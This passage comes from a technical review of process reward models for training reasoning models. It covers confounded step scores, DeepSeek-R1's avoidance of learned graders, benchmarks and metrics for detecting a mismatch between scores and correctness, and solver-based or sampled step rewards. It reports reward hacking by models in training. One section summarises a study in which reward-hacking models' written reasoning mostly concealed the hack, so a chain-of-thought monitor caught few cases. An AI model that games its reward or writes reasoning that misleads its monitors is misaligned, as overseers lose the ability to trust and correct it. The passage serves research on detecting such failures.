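In their notation, $X$ is the reasoning, $Y$ is the score and $Z$ records whether the irrelevant feature is present. The feature influences both what the solution looks like and how annotators label it, which makes it a confounder, a common cause that distorts the relationship between two other things. The PRM learns to predict

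$$E[Y \mid X] = \sum_z E[Y \mid X, Z=z]\,P(Z=z \mid X)$$

If the labels depend almost entirely on the feature, this prediction is close to $P(Z=1 \mid X)$, the probability that the feature is present. The PRM would then be detecting a writing habit. The 43% of reward that disappeared under rephrasing is the kind of effect this would produce, though Tiwari and colleagues did not trace it to the training labels.

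The proposed correction, called a backdoor adjustment, scores the same reasoning with the feature present and with it absent. It then averages the two scores according to how common the feature is overall:

$$E[Y \mid do(X)] = \sum_z E[Y \mid X, Z=z]\,P(Z=z)$$

Suppose a PRM would give a step 0.9 if it contained the word "therefore" and 0.3 if it didn't, and 40% of all steps contain the word. The corrected score is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.54 whether or not the step contains the word, so adding "therefore" no longer raises the score.

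The irrelevant features are not known in advance, so the researchers looked for them inside the PRM. They first trained sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's internal activity into many features of which only a few are active at once, on 18,000 solutions with more than 190,000 steps. They then compared the wrong steps that scored highly with all the others and picked the features whose average activity differed most between the two groups. To correct a score, they set those features to a range of values, had the PRM produce a score for each, and took the weighted average.

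The researchers tested the correction in beam search, where a PRM decides which partial solutions a model continues. Two PRMs guided three models on two datasets, and accuracy rose in all twelve cases, by 0.3 to 3.6 points. Average accuracy went from 57.3% to 60.2% on MATH and from 77.9% to 79.5% on GSM8K. When the researchers altered randomly chosen features instead, the scores barely changed, so their method does find features that matter.

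It is less certain that those features are irrelevant to correctness. The comparison group included both correct steps and wrong steps with low scores, so a feature could stand out because it is common in all kinds of wrong steps. The results support the usefulness of the correction more strongly than the causal explanation for it.

The correction also lowered the scores of misjudged steps by only about 0.04 on average, which would take the step with 5 ≤ x ≤ −5 from 0.973 to roughly 0.93. That can change which of two closely scored candidates a search selects, but it would probably do little in training, where 0.93 is still a strong reward for an impossible statement. Song and colleagues did not train a model on the corrected scores, and a model in training could learn to use features that the correction doesn't cover.

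The method also would not help with a correct opening step that does not lead to a solution. The PRM already scores that step correctly, so there is no bias to remove.

### Why DeepSeek-R1 did without a PRM

The Chinese company DeepSeek made the best-known decision against PRMs, having earlier described a version of GRPO with step scores in *DeepSeekMath*. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that the company trained its new reasoning models without learned graders for mathematics, code and logic. R1-Zero, the first of these models, got one reward for a correct answer and another for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

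The researchers had tried a PRM and listed three problems with it:

- It is hard to define what counts as one step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. Automatic labels may be poor, and human labelling doesn't scale.
- A PRM "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it takes extra computing power and complicates the whole process.

The second problem concerns misjudged steps. The third includes both misjudged steps and accurate scores for solutions that make no progress, because a model can exploit either. The researchers still considered PRMs good at ranking finished solutions and guiding a search, but thought their benefit in large-scale training was too small to justify the resources they required.

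This was a report of experience more than a controlled result. The researchers gave no figures for their attempts with a PRM, and they cautioned that their failures did not mean the approach couldn't work. R1-Zero shows that a model can learn to reason well without a PRM, but not that a PRM would have made it worse. "Inevitably" looks too strong now that Gadetsky and colleagues have completed training runs on PRM scores alone, although their runs lasted 532 updates and R1-Zero's lasted 10,400.

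DeepSeek also avoided learned models that judge only the final result, so its objection was to learned graders in general. It did use learned reward models for tasks such as helpful conversation, where no rule can check the answer. But it limited the rewards based on human preferences to the last 400 of 1,700 updates, because it had found that using them for longer could lead to reward hacking.

DeepSeek has since returned to learned graders for mathematical proofs, because a proof has no final answer to compare with a known one. For *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), its researchers trained a language model to verify proofs and used it to improve the model that writes them. A further check, called meta-verification, tests whether the faults that the verifier reports are real. The researchers also alternate between improving the verifier and improving the prover, which requires the retraining that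 DeepSeek had counted against PRMs in the R1 project. A correct opening line should also be less likely to earn a high score from a verifier that grades whole proofs, because an unfinished proof is a bad proof even if every line is true.

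## How can the mismatch be detected?

Researchers can look for the mismatch before training by scoring solutions the model already writes, and during training by checking which solutions the reward reinforces. The early tests take little compute, but they can't cover the kinds of solution the model only learns to write during training.

### Step scores against final answers

The first test needs a few solutions to each of many problems. The researcher scores their steps, checks their final answers and compares the two. The following scores are invented:

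| Problem | Right solutions | Wrong solutions |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90, 0.85, 0.80 | 0.95 |
| B | 0.70, 0.60 | 0.65, 0.40 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.55, 0.20, 0.10 |
| D | none | 0.45, 0.35, 0.20, 0.15 |

If a high score is anything above 0.5, the counts are:

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| High score | 5 | 3 |
| Low score | 1 | 7 |

Three of the eight high-scoring solutions are wrong. Someone has to read those three to find out whether the grader misjudged their steps or scored them accurately. The proportion that are wrong also depends on the cut-off, since only one solution scores above 0.9 and it is wrong.

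In ordinary mathematics, few wrong solutions contain only correct steps (about 3% in Xie and colleagues' sample). Partial credit is much more common. *Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,000 wrong rollouts from training and found that 88% began with at least one correct step. On average, the steps before the first error made up 34% of the solution.

Comparing the whole distribution of scores avoids the need for a cut-off. However, a PRM can score right solutions higher on average, as in the invented example (0.69 against 0.40 for wrong ones), and still not help to choose between solutions. *Why Deterministic PRM Guidance Underperforms in Discrete Diffusion Reasoning* (2026) reports such a case in models that fill in masked text instead of writing from left to right. Across 42,208 solutions, its PRM gave right ones an average of −0.92 and wrong ones −3.68, where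 higher is better. Yet choosing the top-scoring solution out of eight gave 42.8% accuracy, no better than the 43.1% from a single sample.

Scores can also drift as a solution gets longer. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) tested a grader on a coding agent's unfinished attempts at 500 software problems. The average score rose from 0.431 after 10 steps to 0.852 after 100, although the attempts and their eventual outcomes were the same. Comparing scores only at step 50 would not reveal this drift. The paper concludes that the grader can compare attempts at the same point but can't serve as a general process reward.

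### Ranking solutions to the same problem

GRPO and RLOO compare each solution only with others for the same problem, so the most relevant test does the same. It pairs every right solution to a problem with every wrong one and calculates

$$v = \frac{\text{pairs in which the wrong solution scores higher}}{\text{all pairs of a right and a wrong solution}}$$

with ties counting as half. A perfect grader gets 0 and random scoring gets about 0.5. For the invented scores:

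| Problem | Pairs | Wrong solution higher | $v$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 1.00 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 0.33 |
| D | 0 | – | undefined |

The average over A, B and C is 0.53, slightly worse than chance. If the researcher instead paired right and wrong solutions across all four problems, the wrong one would score higher in only 12 of 60 pairs, or 20%. This grader's scores mostly reflect how easy each problem is. If its scores were the only reward, the wrong solution to problem A would get the largest advantage in its group, and two of the three right ones would get negative advantages.

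The calculation is worth repeating on the full reward used in training. Adding 1 point for a correct answer brings $v$ down to 0 for all three problems. But the wrong solution to problem C that scored 0.55 is still just above its group's mean of 0.54, so training would reinforce it slightly. A low $v$ means that right solutions rank first, but a wrong one can still get a positive advantage.

Problem D has no right solutions, so $v$ can't be calculated, and step credit has the most influence in such cases. Having the model continue from the credited steps can test them. Liu and colleagues tried this on the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME, with 32 attempts at each. They cut each wrong attempt just before its first error and sampled 32 continuations from that point. On eight problems where every original attempt had failed, at least one continuation reached a correct solution.

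That suggests some wrong solutions contain steps worth keeping, but the comparison favours the openings. A problem with 32 failed attempts could get up to 1,024 continuations, and 1,024 fresh attempts might also have solved some of the eight problems. A fair test would use equal numbers of continuations and fresh attempts. In Countdown, an exact solver can determine without sampling whether a wrong solution contains steps worth keeping.

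### Benchmarks for step graders

A developer who uses a published PRM can also look up how well it finds errors. The benchmark *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,400 solutions that twelve open-weight models wrote to problems ranging from grade-school to olympiad level. Annotators with doctoral-level mathematical training marked the first wrong step in each solution, or marked the whole solution as correct. Three annotators had to agree, and the researchers discarded about 30% of solutions, mostly because no three of five annotators agreed.

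In one problem, the task is to find the $n$ between 0 and 180 for which cos $n$° = cos 568°. The solution correctly reduces 568° to 208°, then uses a false identity, cos θ = cos(180° − θ), to get cos(−28°). Its next step, cos(−28°) = cos 28°, is true but no longer helps, since the correct answer is 152. Whether such a step counts as correct is debatable, so the benchmark only requires finding the first error.

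The metric combines accuracy on solutions with an error, $a_e$, and on solutions without one, $a_c$:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,a_e\,a_c}{a_e + a_c}$$

A grader that approves everything gets 0, because it finds no errors.

Song, Su and colleagues (2025) built *PRMBench* to find out which kinds of error graders miss. They had GPT-4o rewrite correct solutions from PRM800K to contain eight kinds of error, such as circular reasoning, missing conditions and contradictions between steps. A ninth category contains alternative correct solutions. The benchmark has 6,216 test cases with 83,456 step labels. Volunteers checked a tenth of the cases and judged over 92% of the changes to be correct.

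*PRMBench*'s metric, the PRMScore, combines F1 scores for detecting wrong steps and recognising correct ones. *MedPRMBench* (2026), a medical counterpart, weights the two scores equally. These F1 scores are calculated over individual steps, so they aren't comparable with *ProcessBench*'s.

| Grader | ProcessBench | PRMBench |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd, 7 billion parameters | 31.5 | 47.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, 7 billion | 73.5 | 65.5 |
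| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, 72 billion | 78.3 | 68.2 |
| GPRM, 14 billion | 75.8 | 74.6 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 61.9 | 66.8 |
| o1-mini as judge | 87.9 | 68.8 (394 cases) |
| People | – | 83.8 |

The newest grader, from *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026), reads the steps that come after the one it is judging. *GPRM* reports that it beats strong baselines on both benchmarks, but the paper's ProcessBench comparison omits the larger Qwen PRM, which scored higher in early 2025. The general-purpose models in these comparisons are also old. On MedPRMBench, GPT-5.4 led with a PRMScore of 75.4%, so newer judges would probably do better on the mathematical benchmarks too.

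A PRMBench score may also be inflated if the grader was trained on PRM800K, the dataset from which PRMBench was built. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) excluded all such graders from its PRMBench comparison for this reason.

An overall score can hide a strong bias towards approval. Song, Su and colleagues found that one grader, ReasonEval-7B, correctly judged 95.5% of correct steps but only 21.2% of wrong ones. A category that matters more for process rewards tests whether a grader notices redundant steps, which may be true but contribute nothing to the solution. The larger Qwen PRM scored 50.4 in this category, about the same as the paper's figure for random guessing, while people scored 80.2. GPRM scored 69.5, a large improvement.

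### Finding the first error is a different job

A grader could get a perfect ProcessBench score and still supply a bad reward. ProcessBench's own data shows one reason:

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| No wrong step | 1,179 | 0 |
| At least one wrong step | 521 | 1,700 |

The zero is by design, because Zheng and colleagues discarded solutions that had a wrong answer but no error that the annotators could find. These made up under 1%, and leaving them out makes sense for a test of error detection. But a Countdown solution that opens with 8 × 3 = 24 and continues with correct arithmetic is this kind of case, so the benchmark doesn't test how a grader would treat it.

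The benchmark also reduces every score to a pass or a fail. A grader that scores good steps 0.51 and bad ones 0.49 would do as well as one that scores them 0.99 and 0.01, although the two sets of scores are very different as rewards. Zheng and colleagues chose the cut-off for two PRMs from Skywork that worked best on the grade-school problems, but training on raw scores uses no cut-off.

Liu and colleagues similarly point out that the location of the first error has a clear right answer, while the proper numerical score for a step rarely does. Even perfect labels need a sensible rule for converting them into rewards. Otherwise, a long wrong solution can receive more reward than a short correct one, as it could in Apple's training run.

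### Why the best of eight can flatter a grader

Before these benchmarks, researchers usually tested a PRM by having it pick the best of several sampled solutions and checking that solution's final answer. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) argued that this test can make a PRM look better than it is. The paper came from Alibaba's Qwen team, which also built ProcessBench.

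In one study, the same model was trained as a process reward model (PRM) on three kinds of step label, and each version was tested both ways. The Monte Carlo labels came from sampling eight continuations from each step and checking whether any reached the right answer.

| Source of labels | Solutions used in training | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
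| Language model as judge | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The two tests rank the graders in opposite orders, but best-of-8 barely separates them, while ProcessBench separates them clearly. The best-of-8 scores differ by only one point, and all three are below the 66.2% from taking the most common answer. Song, Su and colleagues found the same with seven other PRMs. Their best-of-8 scores had a standard deviation of 0.81 points, against 6.40 on PRMBench, and the two sets of scores were almost uncorrelated (−0.05).

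Zhang, Zheng and colleagues explain that models often reach right answers through faulty reasoning, so a strict grader loses accuracy by rejecting those solutions. On ProcessBench's hardest problems, 51.8% of the solutions with right answers contained an error. Most process reward models (PRMs) are also too lenient to detect these errors. On such solutions, every open PRM tested except the team's own found the error less than half the time on average.

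Their third explanation is that some PRMs have turned into answer checkers. For four of them, the lowest step score fell on the final step in more than 40% of solutions. Since the lowest score largely determines which solution is chosen, the test mostly measured how well these PRMs judged the answer. Such a PRM could choose well among finished solutions and still give bad guidance about earlier steps.

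Selection can also improve without better error detection. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) improved selection from 16 solutions by discounting those with many uncertain steps, but detection of wrong steps stayed about the same.

The Qwen team's argument is weaker for graders that are meant to predict success. Monte Carlo labels estimate the chance of reaching the right answer, so a PRM trained on them can reasonably give a low score to a correct step that is unlikely to lead there. ProcessBench would count that low score as a mistake. The test should be chosen according to what the score is supposed to measure.

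### Watching a training run

The basic test during training is to plot the average reward alongside accuracy, measured by the outcome check alone, on problems the model hasn't practised on. If reward rises while accuracy stalls or falls, as in Tiwari and colleagues' runs, the model is probably exploiting the reward. Accuracy needs to be tested often, since one of Gadetsky and colleagues' models collapsed within 50 updates.

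This plot would not have shown the damage in the Countdown project that rewarded valid traces. First-attempt accuracy rose in that project, but the model's responses became nearly identical and it solved fewer puzzles over repeated attempts. A researcher can detect this by counting the different responses to each problem and the number of problems solved at least once.

Both counts need a comparison run that uses only the outcome reward, because ordinary training also makes a model's outputs less varied. The researcher also has to use the same number of samples each time, since more attempts will solve more problems.

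A more direct measure is the share of positive advantage that goes to wrong rollouts:

$$\rho = \frac{\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{wrong}} \max(A_i, 0)}{\sum_{i} \max(A_i, 0)}$$

Suppose a group of eight rollouts has a correct one with an advantage of +2.5, a wrong one with +0.5 and six others below zero. Then $\rho$ is 0.5/(2.5 + 0.5), or about 17%. With an outcome reward of 1 or 0, $\rho$ is always zero, so any value above zero comes from the added process credit. The training program already has the advantages, so recording $\rho$ takes almost no extra computation.

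In an all-wrong group, $\rho$ is 100% whenever the rewards differ, however good the step scores are. Its average over a whole batch would therefore rise if the problems got harder. Reporting $\rho$ separately for mixed and all-wrong groups avoids this. A high value also isn't always bad. A solution that makes 24 correctly and then writes 4 × 6 as its answer deserves some credit, so someone still has to read a sample of the wrong rollouts that training is reinforcing.

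Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) don't include this share among the training-time signals they review in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*. The most common of those signals is KL divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from where they started. They consider it insufficient because it measures the size of a change but not whether the change is good. A model can learn a small trick that earns a lot of reward but barely changes the KL divergence.

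They also describe evaluator stress tests, which work like the rephrasing test but run throughout training. The researcher edits the model's latest outputs and checks whether the grader's scores change more when the format is altered than when the content is damaged. Using the latest outputs means the test also covers habits that the model develops during training. However, Wang and colleagues warn that any measure can lose its value if developers build it into the training objective, because the model will learn to satisfy it.

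### Reading the model's reasoning

Developers might also hope to catch the problem by reading what the model writes before it answers, or by having another model read it. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (October 2026), Yan and Hewitt tested how well this works when the reward is wrong. They trained three open-weight models on three tasks, once with a reward that matched the instructions and once with a reward that favoured something else.

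| Task | Instruction | What the faulty reward favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Stay within a word limit | Exceeding the limit |
| Judging | Score two responses that people had rated equally good | Preferring Gemini's response to Claude's |
| Coding | Write a correct program | Passing some of the tests but not all |

A program could check every output, so the researchers knew exactly when a model was reward hacking. Models trained on the faulty reward hacked in 87% of their outputs on average, compared with 5% for models trained on the correct reward. A monitoring model, GPT-5.6 Luna, read each task and the model's reasoning but not the output. It flagged only 18% of the hacked outputs.

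The models' reasoning was mostly about the task as stated in the prompt. In the length task, models planned to stay within the limit and then wrote up to three times that amount. In some coding runs, the reasoning shrank to phrases such as "Output code". Replacing an older monitor with GPT-5.6 Luna helped a little in the length and coding tasks but caught no more hacks in the judging task, where the reasoning rarely mentioned which company's model had written a response.

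These rewards were more extreme than most step credit because they trained models to do the opposite of what the prompt asked. But removing the open contradiction by hiding the word limit from the prompt did not make monitoring easier on average. A bigger difference is that the faulty rewards scored only the final output, while a process reward scores the written steps that a monitor reads. Training then directly pushes those steps to look good, which could make reading them even less reliable, though Yan and Hewitt did not test this.

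Reading one solution at a time also can't reveal a pattern that appears only across many. A Countdown solution that uses only addition and subtraction looks normal, and a reader would have to see hundreds to notice that the model had stopped multiplying.

The first step of Yan and Hewitt's remedy could also serve as a test by itself. They gave a language model selected outputs from a finished run, with their rewards, and asked it to describe what the reward favoured. In one description for the coding task, the model called the reward "effectively inverted relative to the stated intent". They then trained the models again with the best description in half of the prompts, and the monitor's detection rate rose from 18% to 85%. False alarms also increased, most of all for correctly trained models in the judging task.

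The same comparison could help with step credit. A reader shown a group of Countdown solutions with their rewards could see that the wrong one, which opens with 8 × 3 = 24, had received a higher reward than a correct one, whatever the model had written about its plans. Yan and Hewitt collected their outputs throughout training and wrote the description afterwards, but a developer could start comparing solutions after the first few updates.

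## Can steps be scored by whether the answer is still reachable?

A reachability score depends on what can still follow a step, so 8 × 3 = 24 would score zero when the remaining numbers are 2 and 7. In small puzzles, a program can calculate this score exactly by search. Such a search isn't possible in most mathematics, so developers instead sample continuations from a step and count how many succeed, or ask a language model to rate the position. These estimates usually take more compute than the exact score, and they measure something slightly different.

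### Exact labels in ChainSearch

ChainSearch, the version of Countdown with explicit backtracking, labels every state by whether the target is still reachable. Its puzzles have six starting numbers and a target between 100 and 999, and every intermediate result must be a positive whole number. A computer can search every way to order six numbers, bracket them and choose the operations. Nwadike and colleagues calculate that there are 30,965,760 ways before removing duplicates and illegal calculations.

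The search has to be complete, though. In the puzzle with the target 425, the paper gives the state after 6 × 75 = 450 as an example of a dead end, although the target is still reachable from it. The mistake may affect only the illustration, not the labels.

The researchers trained a model with only 3 million parameters on written searches until it answered 71% of new puzzles correctly. They then tested whether its activations reveal reachability or final correctness, mainly using a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the activations. They measured the probe by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random correct solution above a random wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. For final correctness, the AUROC was already above chance early in a solution and reached about 0.94 by the end. The late figure is less surprising because by then the model has written out most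 of its search. The paper reports that probes can also decode reachability, but gives no comparable figure.

The two labels, "the target is still reachable" and "this solution will end correctly", also each have a direction in the model's activations along which positive and negative cases differ. With one method of finding these directions in the attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, their cosine similarity was around 0.5, where 1 means identical and about 0 means unrelated. The model's signals for the two labels therefore overlap but aren't the same. This is expected, since a solution can leave a dead end by backtracking and can also fail from a promising state.

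Adding these directions to the model's activations had no reliable effect on its answers, though it should have improved them if the directions controlled the model's reasoning. In one of the better settings, out of 256 puzzles, five wrong answers became right and three right ones became wrong. In another, three improved and seven got worse. Steering at more points in the solution changed more answers, mostly for the worse. This is evidence against pushing an already trained model towards reachable states as a shortcut. It isn't evidence against using reachability as a training reward, because training can change the whole model, while steering only adds a fixed vector.

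### Rewards from game solvers

Two experiments from 2026 used solvers to supply training rewards in other puzzles. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and can't pull them, so pushing a box into the wrong corner makes the puzzle unsolvable. In Minesweeper, the player works out from number clues which squares hide mines. In Rush Hour, the player slides vehicles around a grid to let one of them out.

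Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2026) introduce a method called VPR in *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning*. It scores a move 1 if it is among a solver's preferred moves, 0 if it is legal but not preferred, and −1 if it is illegal. In Sokoban, the preferred moves are those that begin a shortest route to a win. In Minesweeper, they are safe squares and certain flags or, if there are none, the least risky guesses. In Sudoku, a wrong digit also scores −1, even if it doesn't yet clash with anything on the board. The model proposes four moves at each state, and training compares their scores with one another. The game then continues from one of the best-scoring moves.

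Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CAST*, use the solver's measure of how far a state is from a win. If $N(s_t)$ is the smallest number of moves still needed, a move scores

$$N(s_t) - N(s_{t+1})$$

A move on a shortest route scores 1, a move that makes no progress scores 0, and one that increases the distance scores below 0. A move into a dead end would make the distance infinite, so the researchers set its score to $-N(s_t)$. They then compress the large values, rescale the scores and add them to the outcome advantage with a weight of 0.1.

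Both experiments started from versions of Qwen3-4B. The table gives the share of games that the model won.

| Method | Game | Before training | Outcome reward only | With solver reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPR | Sokoban | 5.2% | 12.2% | 28.4% |
| VPR | Sudoku | 0% | 29.0% | 80.6% |
| VPR | Minesweeper | 0.2% | 4.2% | 32.6% |
| CAST | Sokoban | 44.3% | 71.9% | 77.0% |
| CAST | Minesweeper | 4.5% | 29.8% | 44.7% |
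| CAST | Rush Hour | 1.1% | 32.5% | 64.7% |

The solver reward helped in every game. The outcome-only figures are from DAPO, the algorithm CAST builds on. Ordinary GRPO did better than DAPO in Rush Hour, at 53.8%, so the solver's contribution there may be smaller than it looks. On levels harder than any in training, CAST won 28.4% on average and DAPO 18.7%.

Wang and colleagues averaged three training runs. The uncertainty that Yuan and colleagues report comes from testing each trained model repeatedly, so it doesn't show how much results would vary between training runs. They also didn't match the total amount of sampling between methods, or compare VPR with training the model to copy the solver's moves. VPR also benefits from the solver choosing which move to play next. A version without the four-way comparison won 22.6% of Sokoban games, still well above the 12.2% for outcome rewards,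 so most of the gain seems to come from the scores themselves.

VPR and CAST treat dead ends differently. Under VPR, a Sokoban push that loses the game scores 0, the same as a harmless detour. If the four proposed moves are one illegal move and three fatal pushes, they score −1, 0, 0 and 0. The fatal pushes are above the mean of −0.25, so training would reinforce them. Under CAST, a fatal move always has a negative score, whatever the alternatives. If every game in a group is lost, the outcome advantage is 0 and the solver score alone determines which moves are reinforced.

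Neither experiment included a version of Countdown where the player must use every number and can't backtrack, but CAST's rule would be simple there. Every complete solution would have the same length, so a step would earn 1 point whenever it kept the target reachable. With four numbers, a step that made the target unreachable would lose the player 3 points if it came first, 2 if it came second and 1 if it came third.

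An exact solver can also take very little compute time. In CAST, solver queries took about 0.0073% of the training time. But even an accurate score can hurt performance if it has too much weight. With a larger weight, the success rate in Sokoban rose quickly, peaked early and then fell. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the solver score crowding out the reward for winning.

### Estimating reachability by sampling

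A mathematical problem usually has too many possible continuations to try them all, so Math-Shepherd, a method from 2024, samples some of them instead. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) describes how a model continues several times from the same step, and the share of continuations that reach the correct answer becomes the step's score, called a Monte Carlo step label. This method requires problems with known answers but no human judgment of the steps.

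The label depends on what the model does next, which can differ from what the step made possible. In the invented cases below, the model must use every number to reach 24 and may start over.

| Starting numbers | First step | Reachable without going back? | Correct continuations | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 4, 6 | 4 + 6 = 10 | No | 6 of 8 | 0.75 |
| 3, 3, 8, 8 | 8 ÷ 3 = 8/3 | Yes | 0 of 8 | 0 |

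The step 4 + 6 = 10 leaves 1, 1 and 10, which can make at most 20. But because the puzzle is easy, the model goes back and multiplies 4 by 6 in most continuations. The label therefore credits a bad step for the model's ability to recover from it. The step even gets the full score if a developer counts a step as good whenever any continuation succeeds, as Alibaba's Qwen team did in its comparison of labels.

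The step 8 ÷ 3 = 8/3 is the right start to a hard puzzle, because 3 − 8/3 = 1/3 and 8 ÷ (1/3) = 24. But a model that never tries dividing by a fraction will fail every time, so the step will be labeled 0. A correct step can also get a 0 by chance. If each of eight continuations has a 5% chance of success, all eight will fail about two-thirds of the time ($0.95^8 \approx 0.66$). Sampling more continuations would make this less likely, but it wouldn't help if the model can't find the path at all.

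Sampled scores are least informative where the model is weakest. Yuan and colleagues tested VinePPO, which estimates the value of each state from sampled continuations. The model trained with it won 6.8% of Sokoban games, 3.0% of Minesweeper games and no Sudoku games, doing worse in all three than the model trained with the outcome reward. The model had solved no Sudoku puzzles before training either, so nearly every continuation probably failed and the moves all scored 0.

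The score also depends on what the model has to do after the cut. In *Promoting Efficient Reasoning with Verifiable Stepwise Reward*, Yue, Dong and colleagues (2025) try to discourage steps that lengthen a solution without improving it. They cut the reasoning near words such as "however" and "so", and have the model answer immediately from each cut. The reward is the change in accuracy from one cut to the next. This measures whether the model can already give the answer, so it may undervalue a good start that needs several more steps.

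Accuracy often stays flat over many steps, so most steps would get no reward. Yue and colleagues therefore give each flat step a discounted share of the next large change, if one comes soon enough. When that change is a drop, a sound step just before a mistake also gets part of the penalty.

### Rewarding the change in the chance of success

Setlur and colleagues argue that a step should be scored on the progress it makes. If $Q_t$ is the chance of a correct answer after step $t$, the score is

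$$A_t = Q_t - Q_{t-1}$$

The table applies both scores to an invented solution that starts with a 30% chance of success.

| Step | Chance of success afterwards | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Restates the problem | 0.30 | 0 |
| Finds a useful equation | 0.60 | +0.30 |
| Makes a sign error | 0.10 | −0.50 |
| States a wrong answer | 0 | −0.10 |

If each step's reward is the chance of reaching the correct answer from there, the model gets 0.30 for restating the problem and another 0.10 for making the error. If the reward is the change in that chance, the model gets nothing for restating the problem and −0.50 for the error. It still gets 0.30 for the useful equation even though the final answer is wrong, whereas an outcome reward would discourage every step, including the equation.

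When researchers rewarded each step by the chance that a strong second model could solve the problem from there, the model in training learned to rephrase the question and never solve it. A strong model can succeed from a rephrased question as easily as from the original, so every rephrasing earned a high score.

The same distinction matters when a search can keep only a few partial solutions. In one of the paper's examples, one step lowers a high chance of success by 0.05, and another raises a lower chance by 0.20. Ranking steps by the resulting chance of success keeps the first and drops the second, even though only the second made success more likely.

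The score also depends on which model writes the continuations. Setlur and colleagues show that if the model being trained writes them, and the values are exact, the update differs from that of an outcome reward only in size. This is because outcome training already favours a step according to how much it improves that model's own results, and the step score adds the same quantity again.

They therefore measure progress with a second model, called a prover. A very weak prover fails from every partial solution, and a very strong one succeeds from every partial solution, so neither can distinguish good steps from bad ones. One way to adjust the prover's strength is to let the original model make $K$ attempts and keep a correct one if there is any. The prover's chance of success is then the original model's pass@$K$.

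Suppose a good and a bad step lead to different chances of success. The table shows how the gap between them changes with $K$.

| Chance after the bad and good steps | Gap with 1 attempt | 4 attempts | 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% and 10% | 8 points | 27 points | 49 points |
| 30% and 60% | 30 points | 21 points | 0 points |

Extra attempts make the difference clearer on a hard problem and hide it on an easy one. In search experiments with Google's two-billion-parameter Gemma model, four attempts worked better than two or 32. The prover can be weaker than the model it helps to train. In reinforcement learning, a two-billion-parameter prover was the best choice for both the two-billion and the nine-billion-parameter model. The prover must still broadly agree with the model in training about which steps help, or the two parts of the reward will conflict.

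The researchers trained a PRM to predict the prover's changes and added its scores to the outcome reward. Accuracy on the MATH dataset was about 7 points higher than with outcome-based training, and the models reached the same accuracy in about a sixth of the training iterations. The smaller model also solved more problems when given up to 128 attempts at each one. After outcome-based training, it did worse at 64 or more attempts than a version that had only imitated worked solutions.

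This is some of the better evidence for crediting good steps in wrong solutions. But the sixfold figure compares training iterations, so it doesn't count the many continuations needed to train the PRM. A PRM's predictions can also be wrong, and the prover stayed fixed while the model in training improved.

### What the continuations cost

In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH problems and cut each solution at five points. From each cut, they sampled four continuations to estimate the chance of success. They gave the text between cuts extra credit equal to the change in that estimate, and counted the continuations as part of the training budget.

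The continuations took 91% of all generated tokens. Five cuts with four continuations each make 20 continuations per solution. If these average half the length of a full solution, they use as many tokens as ten full solutions, which is ten-elevenths (91%) of the total. The researchers discarded this text after scoring it, so 50 training updates with the step reward used as many tokens as 584 without it.

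At an equal number of updates, the step reward led plain GRPO by 1.5 percentage points. At equal tokens, it finished 14.3 points behind. A repeat with twelve new random seeds gave a similar deficit and also tested fewer continuations:

| Continuations per cut | Difference from GRPO at equal tokens | At equal training time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6.8 points | −2.2 points |
| 2 | −11.2 points | −5.1 points |
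| 4 | −14.9 points | −7.8 points |

Training time is the fairer measure for most developers, because hardware can generate many short continuations at once faster than it can train on them, but the step reward still did worse on this measure. Noise in the estimates wasn't the main problem, since random variation between continuations contributed only about 4% of the updates' mean square. In a longer experiment, Singh and colleagues gave four versions of the step reward as much training time as plain GRPO. None of them beat it, and the two closest were 1.1 points behind.

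These results conflict less with *Rewarding Progress* than they seem to. Singh and colleagues sampled continuations from the model in training and didn't test a separate prover. Setlur and colleagues expect the step reward to add no new direction in that case. They also trained a PRM in advance, so they didn't have to sample new continuations for every update. Singh and colleagues did test a predictor that needs less compute, a simple regression on the model's internal activity, much like the probes in ChainSearch. One version finished 0.7 points ahead of GRPO at equal tokens but 0.7 points behind at equal training time.

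This study's main comparisons used small models and solutions of at most 380 or 768 tokens. In VinePPO's own experiments, which used nine continuations at every step and a different training setup, it beat GRPO and took less time than ordinary PPO to reach the same accuracy. Sampled step scores can therefore be worth the extra computation in some settings, but this can't be established by comparing methods at equal updates. In this study, using the tokens to choose problems that the model was likely to solve about half the time worked better, and raised accuracy at equal tokens by 0.8 points on Qwen2.5-1.5B and 1.7 points on Qwen3-0.6B.

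### A language model's own rating

Ni and colleagues asked a language model to rate a position as "sure", "likely" or "impossible". This requires neither a solver nor repeated continuations, but the ratings can be wrong, since even their prompt includes a dead end rated "likely".

Mendes and Ritter (2025), in *Language Models can Self-Improve at State-Value Estimation for Better Search*, trained a model to look one step ahead before rating a position in the Game of 24. During a search, GPT-4o proposed several next steps, and the rating model scored the numbers that each would leave. The best of those scores became the new training target for the original position. In a simplified form,

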